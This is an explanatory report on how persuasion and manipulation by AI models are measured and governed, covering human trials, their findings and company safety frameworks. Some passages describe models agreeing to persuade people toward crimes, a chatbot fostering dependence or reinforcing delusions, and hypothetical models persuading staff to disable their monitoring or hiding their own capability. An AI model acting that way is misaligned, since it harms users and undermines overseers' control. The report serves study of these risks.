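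Even a trial about imaginary supplements can do some harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful to some degree, even when it fails, because it doesn't respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. The researchers also let participants believe that the campaign groups and supplements were real, because a warning would have put them on guard against manipulation. The justification is that the harm was slight and brief. An ethics committee inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work, and every participant had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz about what had really happened.

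These limits affect the results as well as the participants. In cyber tests, evaluators try to draw out everything a model can do. The DeepMind researchers could prompt the model to be more aggressive in simulated conversations than they thought acceptable with real people. The trials with people therefore show what a restrained model achieves, and a malicious operator would have no reason to restrain it. It would also be hard to justify testing manipulation on people who are lonely, very young or mentally ill, although they may be the most vulnerable to it.

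In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that Google is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher, such as in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. Google also plans to study audio, video and images, and models that can act for the user.

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by making a model less manipulative instead of more. They might take people who already use a companion app, give half of them a version that doesn't protest when they say goodbye, and compare the two groups after several months. Nobody would be worse off than without the trial, so researchers could more easily justify including vulnerable people and running it for a long time. But the trial would measure only the harm that existing products do, and would reveal little about what the same model could do for someone who wanted to manipulate people.

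## What persuasion experiments have found

A conversation of about ten minutes with a model can move people's political opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, at least when researchers pay them to take part. Much of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an AISI study of 19 models and over 76,000 people published in *Science* that December. The study estimated how much a model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user each add to its persuasiveness.

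### The largest experiment

The participants were British adults, recruited online between December 2024 and May 2025. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. The experiments used 707 issues, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

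On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It moved those who initially disagreed with that position by 15.2 points. Conversation also moved people further than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Sample size may explain why this conflicts with the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues, who describe the studies that disagree with theirs as smaller. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, researchers need about 1,100 people per group to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

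### What makes a model more persuasive

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (companies' own models) | 0.6 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.3, not statistically significant |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
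| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The effect of size is clearest in open models, because the researchers could give them all the same further training. Among the companies' own models, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. That gain is slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power, so how a company finishes training a model can matter more than the model's size.

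To train for persuasion directly, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to teach a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system. That seems plausible, although the small model in this experiment relied on a much larger one to choose its replies.

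Of the eight sets of instructions tested, the best told the model to give plenty of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from political campaigning did worse than the bare instruction: drawing out the person's own views before arguing, and appealing to their moral values.

Personal information made little difference to how well the model persuaded someone, even when it included their age, politics, initial opinion and reasons for holding it. No method of personalisation added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. These results weaken the common worry that models will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. They are weaker evidence about companion apps, which may have learnt far more about their users than a questionnaire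 can.

### More claims, less accuracy

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

The extra claims were often wrong. When that model was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an automatic checker that the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

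False claims do not seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model trying to produce as many facts as possible may make false claims because it has run out of true ones. A test that measures only opinion change would not distinguish a model that informs people from one that misleads them, so evaluators should check the claims as well.

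### Models against human persuaders

The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so the link with persuasion could have another cause. A later experiment came closer to testing it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had models and people compete to change the minds of British participants on the same policy questions. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the random online workers, whose top prize was £10. These were the results, in points on the 100-point scale:

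| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

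The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that the AI wins by writing more. But the limit changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't show the separate effect of the number of claims. The result may also be specific to typed debates, since a debater who could speak would cover far more material.

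Before this experiment, the evidence suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was only 0.02 standard deviations, but the results varied a great deal between studies.

The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different models and different tasks. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections at length. One of their seven studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), found that reading a model's message changed people's views even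 on divisive policies such as a carbon tax. A model's message can therefore persuade people without being more persuasive than one written by a person.

A larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behavior, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. Evaluators of frontier models need to know what the best current model can do in a long conversation, and an average over so many kinds of message and system is of little help with that.

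### Are newer models more persuasive?

The AI Security Institute used the *Science* study in its 2025 trends report to show that persuasiveness rises as models grow. Its graph plots models by the computing power used to train them, not by release date, so it does not directly show change between generations. The institute also says the trend holds for both companies' own models and open ones. The study supports this only weakly, because the estimated gain from ten times the computing power among companies' models was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

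The models in the contest with debaters, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by 13 to 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the best model in the earlier study, the March version of GPT-4o. Some of this increase may come from the instructions, because the later experiment used only the most effective ones. The increase is modest compared with the growth in cyber capability, where the length of task that models can complete has been doubling every few months.

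How persuasive a model is can depend as much on which company made it as on its generation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment with 19,145 people and seven models, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Instructions to argue with information made only some of the models more persuasive, so evaluators should try several sets of instructions before concluding that a model is unpersuasive.

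### Elections and conspiracy theories

People are harder to persuade when they already know and care about the subject. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is well below the 15.2 points for opponents in the British study, but more than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

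The models' facts were not always accurate, especially when the models supported right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and such a warning could make people more resistant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a trial in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. People changed their minds less if they thought the model was politically biased.

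The effects on belief in conspiracy theories are larger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, or about 11 points if the standard deviation is 25. These trials are good evidence that models can change strongly held beliefs, but weaker evidence about how well a model could spread a falsehood, because the model was arguing against a false belief and had the evidence on its side.

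### How long the change lasts

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured lasted more than a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 people rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

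The remaining 1.9 points suggest that people were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear on the day. But a single conversation seems to matter mainly for decisions made soon afterwards. Changing opinions permanently would probably take repeated conversations, and these trials did not test whether their effects add up.

### Tests without human listeners

Because trials that compare two similar models need so many people, evaluators also use cheaper tests that replace some or all of them.

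OpenAI ran several persuasion tests on its o1 model in 2024, when persuasion was still one of its tracked categories. In one, o1 replied to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Human raters found o1's replies more persuasive than roughly 80% to 90% of those written by people. OpenAI also ran contests between models, including one in which a model tried to persuade another to hand over money and one in which a model tried to get its opponent to say a secret word.

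In Google DeepMind's tests that year, Phuong and colleagues still had Gemini models chat with paid participants and try to get them to click a suspicious link, give away part of their pay or accept a false answer. The researchers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

Ratings of arguments are quick to collect, but a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of how effective a message seems may overestimate how much it persuades. In a contest between models, the losing model gives up only imaginary money and may have weaknesses that people don't share. Such contests are more useful when the danger is that one model will influence others. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), for example, one AI agent tries to change the beliefs of a group of agents, and researchers track how its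 influence spreads or dies out.

Evaluators can also ask a model to play a human listener. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, the original poster had credited one reply, but not the other, with changing their view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right only 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

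The models' mistakes also followed patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many arguments that had failed with the real person, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had worked. The models' responses agreed with one another much more than with people's, so averaging several models would not remove the error. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which is a serious flaw in a test for manipulation.

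Other comparisons look much better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, includes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at about 0.85 to 0.94. The task was easier in one important way, because GPT-4 had to predict a large group's average response, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. A high correlation also means only that the model put the effects in roughly the right order, and it could still have overestimated all of them.

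*Ψ-Bench* (2026) had the same model try to persuade real people and simulated versions of them. A separate model read the conversations and, on one measure, scored the persuader 7.85 with the real people and 7.50 with the simulated ones. These scores show that the two sets of conversations looked similar to the judge, but they are weaker evidence of whether the real people changed their minds.

Evaluators can reasonably use simulated listeners to choose which prompts or models to test on people. Simulated listeners are not yet good enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the newest models may persuade in ways that affect people and older simulated listeners differently.

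### Willingness to persuade people to do harm

Some automated tests measure propensity instead, by asking a model to persuade someone of something harmful and recording whether it tries. These tests don't need a human listener because they don't measure whether the persuasion succeeds.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found that models often refused to help a user commit a crime but agreed to persuade another person to commit it. On the most clearly harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in more than half. GPT-4.1 refused outright on human trafficking but tried on over 15% of topics involving physical violence. The research organisation FAR.AI later repeated the test on newer models and reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had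 become worse.

Developers can act on such results quickly because they already know how to train models to refuse. But like other refusal tests, this one reveals little about what a model can do once someone bypasses its refusals. It also cannot detect a model that influences people without being asked.

### From opinions to actions

A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters switch candidates. Someone who goes from 20 to 24 out of 100 still prefers the same candidate. The number who switch depends on how many people started near the middle.

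Opinion change is also a poor predictor of what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models encourage 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

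The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Fact-based arguments were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. An evaluator who measured only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at getting supporters to act. However, the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so a correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures would be hard to detect.

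Models can also persuade people to donate money. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Google DeepMind found almost no effect on donations in its trials, perhaps because it compared the model with persuasive cards instead of a neutral chat, and asked for donations to unfamiliar groups instead of a famous charity.

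### From experiments to votes

In all these trials, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversations, whereas ordinary users mostly ask chatbots for information. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, the AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, researching political issues with a chatbot that had not been instructed to persuade improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

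Velez and colleagues tested what would happen if a company secretly gave its chatbot such instructions. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

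The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, which would be 9 points if the standard deviation were 25 points, close to the average in the *Science* study. The experiment therefore reproduced the usual result in open conversation but found a much smaller effect in everyday use. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could be chance.

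One reason for the small effect is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people with the persuasive version never saw it mentioned. The mentions were also brief, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users were slightly more likely to find the persuasive version biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company whose assistant argued more forcefully might lose customers.

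The experiment covers one topic and a deliberately cautious set of instructions. The researchers also did not try training the model to persuade, which a company could do. But given the result, a discreet change to a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to shift opinion nearly as much as in paid trials.

The effect on a vote depends on how persuasive a conversation is, how many people have one, and when they have it. Suppose that 5% of voters have one open conversation about a ballot measure, and that support among them rises by 21 percentage points. If they vote the next day, the result moves by about 1 point. If they vote ten months later and only 14% of the effect remains, as in the contest with debaters, it moves by about 0.15 points. These figures are on the high side, because everyone in the American experiment heard arguments against their own view and so had room to be persuaded, and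 because in a real campaign the other side could use a chatbot too.

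## Whether persuasion belongs with the severe risks

A chatbot campaign that moved a close election by one percentage point could change who governs a country. OpenAI would not count this as severe harm, because its definition covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In July the EU made manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory of its code must assess, and in September Google added a category for it.

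This disagreement mixes two questions. One is whether persuasion is dangerous enough to rank with weapons and cyberattack. The other is whether a capability threshold would help reduce the danger. Persuasion could be a real danger even if a threshold is a poor way to address it.

### The scale OpenAI used in 2023

In its first framework, OpenAI rated a model by the kind of human persuasion it could reproduce at almost no cost. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of effort, such as talking to voters one at a time. There were four levels:

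| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | It hardly does, since such articles are everywhere |
| Medium | Like a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Helps biased journalism, election campaigns, scams and phishing |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Could be used to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

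OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated High after safeguards, and to stop developing one that still rated Critical. It called the levels speculative. The category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access.

Mowshowitz rated the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at about 1.5 for persuasion, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). A year later, raters found OpenAI's o1's replies more persuasive than most replies people had written on the same forum. By 2026, models were changing more minds than champion debaters, and were far more persuasive than a conversation with a random person.

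Nobody knows whether that amounts to High. A country-wide change agent has followers, an organisation and years to work in, and nobody has measured such a person's effect on a 100-point opinion scale. If OpenAI had kept the category, its staff would probably have had to argue about what "country-wide change agent" meant while a release depended on the answer.

### The case for leaving persuasion out

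OpenAI explained the removal in 2025 by saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of the five criteria they fail, but the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests severity. The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. An anonymous safety researcher quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) defended the change partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

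A much stronger model could put persuasion back on the list if it was dropped because it isn't severe enough, and better experiments could do so if it was dropped because it is too hard to measure.

The full case for excluding persuasion from the severe risks has three premises: persuasion does not cause harm on the required scale, its harms are gradual and reversible, and the remedies are mostly up to society and online platforms. OpenAI explicitly states only the third. It says many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cites its work with C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where a picture or video came from. It also supported bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

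OpenAI still works on persuasion. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. But it no longer commits to testing each new frontier model for persuasiveness, or to holding back one that scores too high.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe mostly described the change when he spoke to Goldman and Kahn, though he is sometimes counted among its critics. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society, regulators and its own usage rules, and he called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue". Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated content, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming.

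### The case for putting it on the list

Google's threshold, "harmful manipulation level 1", describes a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must come about as people use the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI, so the threshold includes its own version of the net-new test. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google still labels the level exploratory and warns that the level may change substantially.

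Google accepts much of the argument for excluding manipulation but keeps it as a category. It expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other dangers, and it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It uses these points to decide how much to protect a model from theft. A model that reached the capability level for manipulation would also need a safety case before general release.

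Google's framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or quantify severe harm, so outsiders cannot tell how close a model is to the threshold. The category also covers only misuse, so it would exclude a chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it without anyone intending this.

The EU code covers strategic distortion of the "behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The main concerns in the AI Office text are damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. It singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

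Under the code, speed and irreversibility are only "contributing characteristics" of a systemic risk, so a slow, reversible harm can still qualify. The code also treats uncertainty differently from OpenAI's criteria, which exclude from tracking any danger that nobody can measure. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise the importance of precaution where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

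In the document it wrote to comply with the code, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three compulsory risks but not for manipulation. It also sets no risk tiers for manipulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. The policy covers catastrophes, such as the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on society. The policy mentions manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to the people overseeing it. Anthropic suggests that developers may need evidence that their models are not prone to deceive or manipulate users. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack either, so the lack of one for persuasion does not mean that Anthropic considers persuasion harmless.

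### Could persuasion do harm on that scale?

Small persuasive effects can add up across many people. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot about a vaccine during an epidemic, and it dissuades 1% of them from getting it. If the vaccine would have cut each person's risk of dying by one in 500, about 2,000 more people would die. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which does not require the deaths to come from a single incident.

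But this scenario requires a model to push a huge number of people in the same direction without anyone correcting it. The eight-week American experiment with hidden instructions is the closest test so far, and it barely moved opinion, largely because the subject rarely came up. The effect could be larger in an epidemic, when people ask about vaccines more often than they ask about basic income in an ordinary month. Even so, the opinion shifts in paid trials are far from showing that a model could make a million people refuse a vaccine.

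Fraud alone would have to be enormous to qualify as a severe risk. At $10,000 per victim, losses of $200 billion would require 20 million victims. Trials in which people give away a few pence of a bonus provide little evidence for or against fraud on that scale.

A more plausible route to severe harm needs only a few victims, as long as they control something important. An employee of an electricity company might give an attacker a password. An engineer at an AI company might agree to switch off the monitoring of a model that has asked for more freedom. Average opinion shifts reveal little about this kind of danger, because the attacker can keep looking for the one person who gives in. If 2% of employees would hand over a password, and each decides independently, an attacker who approaches 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one. (In practice, somebody might well report the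 first attempt.)

OpenAI's framework still includes persuasion as part of other dangers. Its research category for long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", and the one for undermining safeguards includes deception. But OpenAI has removed the category in which it tested persuasion directly.

This is a good argument for testing persuasion as part of cyberattack and loss of control, but a weaker one for a separate category, since the harm would come from the stolen password or the missing monitor. A separate category has the practical advantage that someone has to run the tests. A cyberattack test on a simulated network with no staff cannot show whether a model could have persuaded someone to give it access.

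### Are the harms slow and reversible?

The experiments partly support OpenAI here, since most of a model's effect on opinion fades within months. However, people may be unable to undo what they do while persuaded. The winner of a November election stays in office even if voters change their minds in December, and someone who has sent their savings to a fraudster may never get them back. Such a harm can meet the "irremediable" part of OpenAI's criterion even if the belief behind it lasts only a week.

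Mowshowitz agrees with the criterion's purpose, which is to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. He objects that persuasion could prevent its own correction, because the people who ought to stop it would have been persuaded not to. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people that it was not at that level.

The experiments provide no evidence that current models can do this, but a preparedness framework is meant to cover future models too. The first biology trials found no clear uplift either, and companies were right to keep testing.

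The better reply to Mowshowitz is that persuasion has been improving much more slowly than cyber capability. The AI's lead over coached debaters also seems to come largely from writing more, and that advantage should be limited because people will read only so much. Both are reasons to doubt that persuasiveness will keep rising until a model can convince anyone of anything. They are less reassuring about a model that speaks, or one that someone has confided in for a year, because the trials did not test those.

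### Are the remedies outside the company?

Provenance labels help when someone passes off an invented video as real. They help much less in a private conversation with a chatbot, where the user already knows a machine is writing. Participants in the 2024 and 2025 election experiments also knew this, and the models still changed some of their minds.

Society has to supply part of the remedy for other dangers too. In the same framework, OpenAI promises to contribute to better pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence policy, but it still tracks biological and cyberattack risks. Mowshowitz agrees that society should handle many of the ordinary problems of persuasion, but he doubts that any social response could cope with a model at the High or Critical level as defined in 2023.

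OpenAI argues more convincingly in its 2026 document for regulators that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release. Whether an influence campaign succeeds depends on its audience, its timing and the fake accounts that spread it, none of which exist in a laboratory. A company that watches for coordinated misuse can also close the accounts without first working out how persuasive its model is.

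Monitoring has gaps, though. The company can see who ran a campaign and what they wrote with its model, but not how many readers changed their minds, so its reports are better evidence of attempts than of harm. It also cannot monitor people who use downloaded models, so a propagandist banned from ChatGPT can switch to one of those.

### Harm to vulnerable people

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children", people who know little about AI, and people who live in authoritarian states. She complained that OpenAI had ignored context.

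OpenAI could answer that the framework is for mass harm and that its other safety work deals with harm to individuals. But rare harms to individuals add up across many users. If a chatbot had 500 million users and contributed to the death or grave injury of one in 100,000, that would be 5,000 people. This rate is hypothetical, and persuasion trials would not help find the real one. A trial with 10,000 participants would include, on average, only 0.1 such cases, and the people most at risk should not take part.

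A model does not need to be especially persuasive to do this kind of harm. A chatbot can make a delusion worse just by agreeing with it. This depends on the model's propensity to agree, so a threshold for persuasive capability could miss it completely. Tests of how a model responds to a distressed user would be more useful, as would good records of what happens after release.

The EU code requires some of those records. Under the AI Office text, a company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was directly or indirectly involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. It must also look for cases in police and media reports. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, and under the European Commission text, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. These reports should help investigators find cases, but establishing that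 a chatbot caused a death would also require closely examining the conversations and the person's state of mind before the conversations began.

### Would a threshold help?

A threshold is useful if a company can tell roughly when a model has reached it and knows what to do next. When OpenAI found signs in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it could tighten its security and pause some of the work. For persuasion, it is harder to tell when a model has reached a threshold and to know how to respond.

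Google's threshold applies to manipulation in high-stakes settings, where researchers cannot ethically test it. Researchers also need thousands of people to detect a small difference between two models. If a model did reach the threshold, it is unclear what the company should remove. Dangerous questions about viruses are a fairly narrow set of requests, whereas persuasion uses the same skills as teaching and explaining, such as arguing from facts and evidence. A company can refuse to help with a scam or a covert political campaign, but it should do that whatever its model scores.

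For these reasons, OpenAI had a reasonable case for taking persuasion off its tracked list but, as Mowshowitz pointed out at the time, a much weaker one for also leaving it off the research list. OpenAI's own references to social engineering imply that persuasion could contribute to severe harm, which is the main test for a research category. Putting persuasion on that list would commit the company to researching it without requiring the company to set a threshold.

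That research could start with phishing, which is a narrower subject than political opinion. Many companies already send their own staff fake phishing emails. With an employer's agreement, evaluators could test whether a model gets more passwords out of trained employees than a human specialist does, and how often someone reports the attempt. If the model did much better, the company could respond with the safeguards it already has for cyberattack.

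## Dividing effort between the areas

A phishing trial would take up specialists and weeks of work that evaluators could use for tests involving viruses or computer networks. Companies and governments publish which dangers they test for, but rarely how they divide their effort among those dangers.

Evaluators mainly have to divide staff, computing power and the days before a release. Staff are hard to move between areas because, for example, a virologist can't build a simulated company network. Computing power matters most in cyber, where a model may need 50 million tokens for a single task, while a few hundred biology questions use very little. Time is short in every area, so a programme that wants to do more in one has to decide months ahead, when it hires people and builds tests.

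### What makes an area worth more effort

The obvious starting point is expected harm, the chance of a disaster in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it generally chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm. It also looked for areas where government expertise would help and where it would not duplicate others' work.

Some duplication is useful. An outside group that repeats a company's virology test will learn little about the model, but it can check whether the company's report was accurate. A fifth group running the same test would add almost nothing.

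Evaluators need to test more often in areas where models improve faster. At the rate the British institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete more than doubles in six months, so six-month-old results are a poor guide to current models. Persuasiveness has risen much more slowly, so a persuasion trial stays useful for longer.

Testing also matters most when a model is close to a threshold. A quick check is enough for a model far below it. Once a model is well above it and the safeguards are in place, another high score changes nothing. This has happened with novice-level biology tests. OpenAI and Anthropic already apply the corresponding safeguards to their best models, so they learn more from testing for the next threshold up.

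If a company would release a model with the same safeguards whatever a test's score, the test may be good science, but it won't prevent any harm.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator can run only one more test and has to choose between two areas. A disaster in area A is very unlikely but would kill a million people. A disaster in area B is much more likely and would kill a thousand.

| | Area A | Area B |
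|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that a test changes a preventive decision | 1% | 30% |
| Expected deaths that the test prevents | 10 | 30 |

Suppose area A is ten times as dangerous as area B. Testing B could still be worth three times as much as testing A, for example if the test in A is so crude that nobody would delay a release because of it, while the test in B gives a clear answer that a company would act on.

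The last row assumes that the changed decision would prevent the whole disaster. If it would prevent only half the deaths in B, the tests in A and B would be worth 10 and 15. The ranking is also sensitive to the other numbers. The two tests would be equally valuable if the one in A had a 3% chance of changing a decision instead of 1%, or if a disaster in A were three times as likely.

B should not necessarily get all the effort, because the first test in an area usually reveals more than the second. If each further test in B prevented half as many expected deaths as the one before, the first three would prevent 30, 15 and 7.5. After two tests in B, the evaluator should therefore turn to A, where the first test would prevent 10.

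Cost also matters, and it varies widely. A full attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on the British institute's best-known cyber range cost about $85. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, enough for more than 22,000 such attempts. A biology trial is the better use of money only if it is far more informative than a run on a cyber range, which it may well be.

### Putting numbers on biological risk

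Researchers have tried to replace invented numbers like these with real estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters for a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people.

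The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT, the troubleshooting test that companies still use. The difference of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths in the year.

The experts also estimated how much preventive measures would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models also had to stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, so a test whose results led governments and companies to adopt them would be very valuable.

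The experts were much worse at predicting AI progress. Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. A programme that planned its hiring around their forecasts would have been about five years late.

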